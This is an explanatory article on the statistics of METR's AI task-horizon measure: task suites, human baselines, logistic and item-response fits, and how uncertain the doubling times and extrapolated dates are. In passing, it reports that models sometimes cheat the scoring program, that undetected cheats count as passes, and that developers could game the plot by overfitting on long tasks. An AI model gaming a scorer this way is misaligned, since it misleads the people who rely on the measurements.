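# How uncertain are AI task horizons, their doubling times and the dates extrapolated from them?

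## What a task horizon is and how it is measured

A task horizon expresses the ability of an AI model (here always a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude) as a length of human working time. The usual version is the 50% horizon, the human time at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. To estimate it, testers give the model many tasks, note how long a skilled person needs for each one, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to that time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizons of the leading AI models have grown roughly exponentially with release date, and forecasters extrapolate this trend to estimate when AI could do AI research on its own.

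GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore largely an average over tasks GPT-5 could do and tasks it could not, rather than an even chance on every task, and a different selection of two-hour tasks could have given a different horizon.

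The 2 hours 17 minutes is also how long the work takes a person, not GPT-5. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. A horizon therefore does not directly measure how long an AI model can run unattended. A series of short tasks also does not count as a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

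METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. A horizon therefore doesn't measure the share of all work that an AI model can do, and a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do half of what people do in a working day. Horizons can differ greatly for other kinds of work. In a note METR published nine months after the original paper, one of the paper's main authors estimated that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

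### Tasks, people and runs

Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) are useful for only a few years, because AI models fail nearly everything at first and later pass nearly everything. No single one can therefore compare an AI model from 2019 with one from 2025. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, explained in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview podcast on AI safety research, that METR wanted to plot the whole period on one vertical axis. The time a person needs for a task can serve as that axis because it applies equally to a three-second question and a day-long project. Rein also wanted to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires, because AI models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do but struggled with mundane jobs that had many steps.

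*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, describes the first task suite, TH1, which had 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them, called SWAA (software atomic actions), which take a person between one and thirty seconds. Without them the suite could not have measured AI models from before 2023. In one, the task is to pick which of four files is a shell script, and the right answer is the file named "run.sh". Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems,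 each counted as eight hours long.

METR measured human times by paying people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks under timed conditions. Most had attended leading universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, while their ordinary mean is two and a half. The geometric mean reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. Using the ordinary mean would make the averages about 25% longer.

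METR ignores failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, though only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. A failure after six hours is some evidence that a task is long, but Rein said that METR would need many more attempts per task to make good use of it. According to the METR note, baseliners also often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no human timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

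The human times used to measure task horizons are those of competent outsiders, such as a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

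The AI model then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's later practice. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and has limits on time and on how much text it may produce. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. Each run ends as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. On HCAST this is the target that baseliners had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

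### The statistics in plain terms

After the runs, every task has a human time and a success rate. Success rates are mostly high for short tasks and low for long ones, with a lot of scatter. METR fits a logistic curve to these data. The curve is S-shaped, starting near 100% for very short tasks and falling towards zero for very long ones.

A logistic curve is easiest to explain using odds, which are the number of successes per failure. An AI model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts has odds of 4. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 20% they are a quarter. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 1.4 at 80%, zero at 50%, and minus 1.4 at 20%. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line can describe them, whereas a straight line fitted to success rates would eventually go above 100% or below zero. A logistic curve is the straight line for log-odds converted back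 into percentages. METR's version assumes that log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, which means that multiplying the length of a task by a given factor always divides the odds of success by the same amount.

An AI model might have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon (the human time at which the fitted success rate is 80%) of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found gaps of about this size, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Between 24 minutes and two hours, this model's fitted odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Another fivefold increase in task length divides the odds by four again, so the fitted success rate on ten-hour tasks is 20%. The horizon and the slope (how fast the log-odds fall) determine the whole curve, so results on tasks of a few seconds can shift the estimate for tasks of many hours.

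A 95% confidence interval shows how much the measured horizon might have differed with a different sample of tasks and runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the METR note, its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. To calculate the interval, METR's software draws a new suite at random from the old one, so that some tasks appear twice and others drop out. It refits the curve, records the horizon, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those horizons. Redrawing cannot reveal an error shared by every draw. For example, if the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every refitted horizon would be too long as well.

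### From seven months to 3.6

In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of a task horizon to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing AI systems by the human working time within which they could match experts. METR measured it. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is about 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months. The most recent point, o3, lay above the line.

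Within a year the suite was too easy. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it acknowledged that the newest AI models failed relatively few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who had joined METR, reported the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the specific number literally. By May METR warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR reported, in its summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper bound on what that AI model could do.

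METR then built a suite of harder tasks, called TH2 here. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public AI models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. The older doubling time of seven months was measured on different tasks as well as in different years, so some of the drop to 3.6 months may come from the change in tasks rather than from faster AI progress.

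### The chain from a run to a date

A forecast date for automated AI research is derived in several steps, starting from whether individual runs of a task pass or fail. With six or eight runs per task, chance still has some effect on every success rate, and an undetected cheat counts as a pass. The choice of tasks adds more error. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. It estimated that the resulting error in a horizon is often a factor of two in both directions.

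METR's calculation treats the human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but ErnestScribbler could not test for one suspected bias, that stronger human baseliners had worked on the harder tasks.

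The fitted curve adds further error because it assumes a straight line in log-odds. For recent AI models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the curve's shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. By that estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

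Fitting a trend line through the horizons removes part of the error. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every AI model's horizon comes out too long, which shifts the whole line upwards but barely changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted their doubling time, which had a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, more than any single horizon. However, the line is fitted to few points, which is especially a problem for estimating the recent trend. The paper had just seven frontier AI models (those with the longest horizon at their release) from 2024 and 2025.

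The shared error matters again for extrapolated dates, because a date depends on the height of the trend line as well as its slope. A common target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, which is nine and a half months at the November 2026 pace and about eighteen at the older one. If the true starting horizon is half of 27 hours, reaching the target takes one more doubling time. Using 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, for the date of reaching a one-month horizon. The interval does not account for future changes in the trend or for the gap between tidy, automatically scored tasks and real work, and they attributed most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

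## How the logistic curve produces a horizon

For each AI model, METR's curve has two adjustable numbers: the 50% horizon, h, and the slope, β (beta). With t for the human time of a task, p for the chance of success and ln for the natural logarithm, Kwa and colleagues wrote its straight line in log-odds as follows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The right-hand side is zero when t equals h, which is the 50% point. Undoing the logarithms gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

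p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The odds of success are the horizon divided by the length of the task, raised to the power of the slope, β. With a slope of 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of 2 and a task a tenth as long has odds of 10. With a slope of 0.5, those odds are only 1.4 and 3.2, because success depends less on length. In the original paper, 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Some papers use base-2 rather than natural logarithms, which multiplies the slope by 0.69 but leaves the curve unchanged (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

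Psychologists score tests with nearly the same equation, but they estimate the difficulty of each question from the answers people give. METR instead uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. A model's horizon is therefore in minutes or hours, and the results of other AI models don't affect it.

### Fitting the curve

METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. In practice its software maximises this sum, the weighted log-likelihood:

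Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

Here S is the share of runs in which the AI model passed a task, p is the curve's prediction for that task, w is a weight, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. Every term is zero or negative, so each one is a penalty for a bad prediction. The penalty for a failed run is 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, 2.3 if it predicted 90%, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. It grows without limit as the predicted chance approaches 100%.

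Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. One family, for example, consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and an AI model that can make a small crossword is more likely to manage a larger one. In the TH1.1 suite, families contain between one and 20 tasks. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March 2026 note.

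Two properties of the best-fitting curve explain most of its odd behaviour. Its weighted average predicted success rate equals the AI model's weighted average observed rate, and its weighted errors have no straight-line trend against the logarithm of human time. Both properties follow from setting the derivatives of the sum to zero. A curve with both properties can still be wrong over wide ranges of human time, as long as its errors balance.

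### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any AI model METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket is one quarter, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is 10.3, so β is ln 4 divided by ln 10.3, or about 0.6. With a slope this shallow, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third, whereas a slope of 1 would halve them.

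With these two numbers, the curve predicts success on 98% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 91% at 15 minutes and 37% at 30 hours. It also gives predictions for lengths METR has never tested. It puts the 20% horizon at about 123 hours, or three working weeks, four times as long as the longest task in the suite.

The same two numbers determine the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons, so these are not separate measurements. METR warned in its earlier note on the limits of the measure that doing better on very hard tasks can lower an AI model's 80% horizon. Suppose that a successor to Opus 4.6 matched it on short tasks and did better on the longest ones, and that the new fit gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would be 16 hours divided by 16, or one hour. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so the successor would appear less reliable despite doing at least as well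 at every task length.

The formula also gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but almost no evidence supports this number. METR estimated in its note that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no AI model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

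### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

AI models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them. The logistic curve makes little allowance for this, because its predictions approach 100% quickly as tasks get shorter. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the AI model succeeds in 90% of runs, the average penalty per run is 0.69, the same as if the curve had predicted 50%. Occasional failures on easy tasks can therefore count heavily against a steep curve.

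A shallower slope reduces the penalty by lowering predicted success on short tasks, but the curve has only one slope, so it becomes shallower everywhere. Because the fit balances its errors, a curve that still overestimates success on the shortest tasks has to underestimate it on medium-length tasks and overestimate it again on the longest. For an AI model as strong as Opus 4.6, the 80% point is among the medium-length tasks and the 50% point is near the long end, so its estimated 80% horizon is too short and its 50% horizon too long.

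METR measured the size of this effect by altering the data. It counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, left the other results unchanged, and fitted the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The two new horizons imply a slope above 0.9. The new curve is higher than the old one for tasks up to five or six hours and lower beyond that. Its predicted success rate on 30-hour tasks is about 25%, down from 37%.

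A quarter of Opus 4.6's measured horizon depended on how it did at tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Nine hours isn't a better estimate, though, because Opus 4.6 did fail some of those tasks. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in the same test. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper limit of what the task suite can measure.

The failures responsible seem to be on tasks of between one and 15 minutes, because the horizons changed by less than 10% when METR also tried leaving out the few-second SWAA tasks. Some of the one-to-15-minute tasks may be harder than their human times suggest. Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which would make a failure on a three-minute task much less surprising than the logistic curve implies.

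### The end of the curve with no tasks

To measure a 50% horizon well, testers need many tasks of about that length, on which the AI model succeeds about half the time. Longer tasks on which it nearly always fails also help, because they determine the bottom of the curve. METR's suite has many such tasks for an AI model with a horizon of ten minutes. For Opus 4.6, there were 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours. The fitted success rate at 30 hours was still 37%, so the tasks covered only the upper part of the model's S-shaped curve.

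Quite different curves fit the upper part. One is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last. A Weibull curve with the same 80% and 50% horizons as Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 34% at 30 hours, only three percentage points below the logistic curve. At 167 hours, one working month, the logistic curve gives 17% and the Weibull curve 8%. Results from tasks of up to 30 hours could not show which curve is more accurate.

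Because so little data constrains this end of the curve, results on a few long tasks can also shift it substantially. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* suggested that an AI developer would gain most by succeeding at tasks of eight hours or more, whether through luck or overfitting (training too closely on similar tasks).

Failures on short tasks distort the slope more because the suite is missing tasks at the long end. If it contained many tasks of 50 or 100 hours, and Opus 4.6 failed nearly all of them, a slope as shallow as 0.6 would fit badly. Failures on easy tasks would still make the slope shallower, but failures on the long ones would make it steeper. METR also said the distortion is especially strong because the right-hand tail has no meaningful constraint.

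### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software did not maximise the log-likelihood alone. It maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians often add a penalty of this kind, called regularization, to stop a fit with little data from producing extreme values. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that the length of a task had no influence on success, which is an odd value to favour when AI models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

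The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, but its effect on the 50% horizon depended on the strength of the AI model. It applied to the slope and not to the horizon, so the average predicted success rate still had to match the average observed rate. Under this condition, a curve that flattens pivots around the middle of the data. A strong AI model's 50% point is among the longest tasks, to the right of the pivot, where flattening raises the curve and lengthens the horizon. A weak AI model's 50% point is to the left, where flattening lowers the curve and shortens the horizon. Together, these errors would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. The penalty generally shortened 80% horizons for weak and strong AI models alike.

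Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed more. METR's code still includes the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which is large enough that the penalty has no practical effect.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the regularization and found that it had little effect on the trend. That was a reasonable result in 2025, when even the longest horizon was well within the range of task lengths. A 20% error is small compared with nearly twelve doublings, but it is large when comparing two AI models released a month apart.

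### Other curves through the same results

METR found one mistake, so it checked how much its other choices mattered. It fitted about a dozen curves to the same results, concentrating on Opus 4.6 because that model was the most sensitive to the choice of curve.

Several of the alternatives allow for failures on easy tasks. The simplest multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a predicted failure rate of at least one in 200. This ceiling is loosely based on research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% so slowly that, with the same 50% and 80% horizons as Opus 4.6's logistic curve, it would predict only 92% success on one-minute tasks. The Weibull curve predicts slightly less success on short tasks than the logistic curve does.

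METR also tried changing the penalty for bad predictions while keeping the curve. One version minimised the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, which can never be more than 1, so a failure on an easy task no longer carries an enormous penalty. Another version, the beta-binomial, combined the reliability ceiling with an allowance for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for a particular AI model. This allowance makes eight failed runs on one easy task count as fewer than eight independent failures, because a single hidden difficulty could explain them all.

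METR's third approach was to estimate success rates without a formula. It took a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, and it also fitted smooth curves that follow the data locally. In a rolling average, a failed ten-minute task cannot affect the estimate at 12 hours, but the estimate is unstable because it depends on the few tasks near that length. The local curves also don't have to fall steadily as tasks get longer. When METR added random noise to the human times, one of the local methods sometimes produced a curve that never crossed 50%, so it gave no horizon.

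The common-slope curve keeps the logistic formula but uses the same β for every AI model, and only h differs between them. Opus 4.6 then gets a slope based mostly on other AI models' results. METR published figures for some of these curves after a correction for noisy human times, along with the percentage change the correction made. Working back from them gives the approximate uncorrected horizons for Opus 4.6:

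| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The reliability ceiling makes little difference, probably because an allowance of half a percent is too small to account for Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of a few minutes. The common slope has a much larger effect. It is about 0.84, well above Opus 4.6's own slope of 0.6, and gives horizons similar to those METR got by counting every short task as a success.

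Across all the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other AI models generally varied less. METR did not spend long on each method and acknowledged that some might contain mistakes, so the size of the spread is only a guide. The direction of the differences is more informative. The 50% horizons were mostly shorter and the 80% horizons often longer, as one would expect if the standard slope is too shallow. Nearly all of these horizons were within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which was already very wide because of the limited choice of tasks.

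### Testing the curves on results they had not seen

A more flexible curve usually matches the data used to fit it more closely, even if the extra detail is only noise. METR therefore compared the curves on results it had not used to fit them. For each AI model and each family of tasks, it removed the model's attempts at that family, fitted each curve to the model's remaining results, and used the curve to predict the missing ones. Removing whole families mattered because tasks in a family can be so similar that a model's result on one nearly reveals its result on another.

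The common slope gave the best predictions, whether METR scored them by squared error or by likelihood. METR also tried moving the separate slopes part of the way towards their average. The predictions improved the further it moved them, and were best when all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model evidently added more noise than information. Most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull curve and one of the local methods predicted almost as well as the common slope.

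Fithian repeated the comparison with a different division of the data and 12 measures of accuracy. The common slope beat METR's standard curve on all but one, a measure that depends only on the horizons around the 50% level and counts every task equally. When large task families were given less weight, the common slope did better on that measure too. METR had also tried flexible curves called splines, which did not beat the common slope, probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each AI model. A single spline shared by all the models does better. METR had earlier explained that it did not use splines in its standard method because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, it had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and reproducing its results already took about 300,000 separate fits.

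The held-out tests are good evidence that the standard method fits too many slopes, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.6's horizon was 8.4 hours rather than 12. The scores average over all AI models and task lengths, and most of the tasks are much shorter than eight hours. A curve could therefore score best overall and still be wrong around 12 hours for the strongest model. The common slope also assumes that success falls off with task length at the same rate for every model. If it falls off more slowly for newer models, a slope estimated from older ones will make their 50% horizons too short. The data available in March 2026 could not settle this, because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 reliably failed.

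If all AI models share a common slope, each one's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by the same number, about 5.2 on these figures. The 80% horizon then adds no information beyond the 50% horizon. No AI model can have an unusually long 80% horizon relative to its 50% horizon, and the two horizons must double at the same rate.

### What the shape leaves open

Some researchers have used the curve's shape to study how AI models fail during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Fitting a Weibull curve can test this idea, because the curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Gus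 Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's data and found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then concluded that AI models' failure rates do fall during a task.

Zhao showed that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks were hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half were easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, the average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks and 50% on three-hour tasks. Someone who treated all the tasks as a single process would conclude that the chance of failure, given no failure so far, was 27% in the first hour, 20% in the second and 14% in the third. But the failure rate is constant within every task, and only appears to fall because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

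This holds for any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, which means any AI model whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. A mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce such a curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. Opus 4.6 has a slope of 0.6, well within this range, so its shallow curve is no evidence that its failure rate falls after the first few hours of a project.

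Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of a single success on a two-hour task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five leading AI models on TH1, both runs in a pair succeeded more often than expected under a constant rate, which points to a failure rate that rises during a task. The result rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and on TH1.1 it depends on how METR obtained the human times. It might also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, which is not possible with METR's suites.

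## Fits that let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

METR's curve gives an AI model the same chance of success on every one-hour task, although the model may always pass some and always fail others. An item-response model, a method also used to score exams, instead gives each task its own difficulty. It estimates task difficulties and AI models' abilities together from one table of passes and failures. A task that nearly all AI models fail counts as hard, even if a person can do it quickly.

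Difficulties estimated this way have no natural unit, so a further equation is needed to get back to hours and minutes. It predicts each task's difficulty from its human time and allows the prediction to be wrong:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the slope. f(t) is the average difficulty of tasks with human time t. The family effect is how much harder or easier a task family is than expected from its human times, and the task effect is the same for a single task. If both effects are zero and f is linear in the logarithm of t, the equations reduce to the common-slope curve that predicted best in METR's comparison.

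### Nguyen and Fithian's two fits

Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published two new fits to METR's public results in October 2026. Their spline fit keeps the common slope and has no family or task effects, but replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline can bend but never fall as human time rises. All 26 AI models share it, so all their results help determine its shape.

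Their item-response fit uses the same kind of spline and adds the family and task effects. It does not need METR's square-root weighting, because the family effects already account for how similar tasks within a family are. It also allows for correlation between an AI model's repeated runs of one task. If runs were independent and the common-slope curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were. Some of this agreement arises because certain tasks are hard or easy for every AI model, which the task effects account for. The rest is specific to one AI model on one task, and a correlation parameter accounts for it, as in METR's beta-binomial curve.

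To test the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions by likelihood, by squared error, and by two measures that depend only on the horizons around 50% and around 80%. They calculated each score with three weightings (every task equal, every family equal, and METR's compromise). Both new fits beat the common-slope curve on all twelve resulting scores.

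The improvement is real, but most of it came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AI models, and for the strongest ones the new curves almost coincide with the common-slope curve. The twelve scores are therefore a good reason to revise the horizons of AI models from around 2024, but they give little reason to revise those of the newest ones.

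### The flat stretch and what it does to horizons

Between 2 and 30 minutes, the spline is nearly flat, meaning that average difficulty barely rises with human time. A slight gain in ability therefore lengthens the horizon a lot in this range. This affects the AI models from around 2024, whose horizons fall within it.

On METR's chart, an AI model with a 15-minute horizon is nearly two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon. But in the item-response fit, the two have similar success rates on tasks of every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

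A straight line can't follow the flat stretch, so it misplaces the 50% point of any AI model whose horizon falls there. METR estimated horizons of 2 to 15 minutes for six AI models, including GPT-4o. The new fits changed these horizons substantially, moving some outside METR's original 95% intervals. Those intervals don't account for changes in the curve's shape, because METR's resampling refits the same shape every time.

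The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of this length in general, or only for the tasks METR chose. There is also no reason why difficulty should continue along the straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty flattened again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, horizons would rise quickly through that range even if the underlying ability improved no faster than before. Horizons would stall if difficulty steepened there instead.

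Fithian and Nguyen also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to human time. An ability scale has no fixed zero or unit, so they chose both to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The resulting chart nearly matched METR's, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to the new horizons from the same fit.

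They attribute this to the flat stretch being small. An AI model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and over the whole suite a straight line is close enough to the spline to rank and space the AI models correctly. METR's chart thus seems to show relative ability well but to have misleading labels, in minutes and hours, over part of the scale. That is more reassuring for the trend, which Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute, than for anyone who needs the label itself, for example to say when AI models will be able to do a month of work.

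### Why spread moves the 80% point and not the 50% point

To get a horizon from an item-response fit, one has to average over tasks of the same length. For an AI model with ability α, the predicted success rate on tasks of length t is

p(t) = average of 1 / (1 + e^(βθ − α))

where the average is over the difficulties θ of such tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's fit these difficulties follow a bell curve centred on f(t), whose width comes from the family and task effects together. No simple formula exists for this average, so they calculated it numerically.

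As a simplified example, suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1.5. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as hard for the model as an average task four times as long, and the other half are only as hard as an average task a quarter as long.

| Human time | Average task | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Mean of hard and easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
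| 48 minutes | 80% | 33% | 97% | 65% |
| 22 minutes | 93% | 61% | 99% | 80% |

At two hours, easy tasks raise the mean success rate exactly as much as hard ones lower it, so the 50% horizon stays at two hours. At 48 minutes, the AI model succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task of average difficulty. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, easy tasks can raise the mean only a little above that, while hard tasks can lower it much more. The mean reaches 80% only at 22 minutes, so the spread in difficulty more than halves the 80% horizon.

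The effects of harder and easier tasks cancel exactly at 50% only if difficulties are symmetric around their average. If faults made one task in twenty impossible, the success rate at two hours would fall from 50% to 47.5%, and the 50% horizon would be slightly shorter.

Averaging also makes the curve shallower. Every task in this example has a slope of 1.5, but a logistic curve drawn through the averaged 50% and 80% points has a slope of 0.82, close to the common slope of about 0.84 in METR's data. A suite whose tasks vary widely in difficulty should produce a shallow curve, even if each task separates strong AI models from weak ones quite sharply.

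### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

In February 2026 the statistical blogger Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR had ignored how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and had therefore overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. Moss fitted an item-response model to the TH1.1 results. In that fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

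Moss then calculated two kinds of 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random, which is more useful to someone about to give the model a task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes.

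The argument assumes that METR's figure is a typical horizon. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, disputed this in the comments on the updated version of Moss's post. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to the results for all tasks of about an hour, including the unusually hard ones. METR never estimates the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, so it cannot calculate a typical horizon. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's method typical, but doubted that it was marginal either, because METR never explicitly averages over difficulties.

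Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. An explicit average over difficulty is necessary only after a fit has separated the tasks by difficulty. METR's fit does not separate them, so the hard tasks are still in the success rates and have already flattened the curve. Applying Moss's correction to METR's figure would count the spread in difficulty twice. Nguyen and Fithian's framework supports Kwa and Barry's argument, since it defines a horizon through the average success rate on tasks of a given length and treats METR's curve as one estimate of that average. The logistic shape may still be somewhat wrong for an averaged curve, but that is a much smaller problem.

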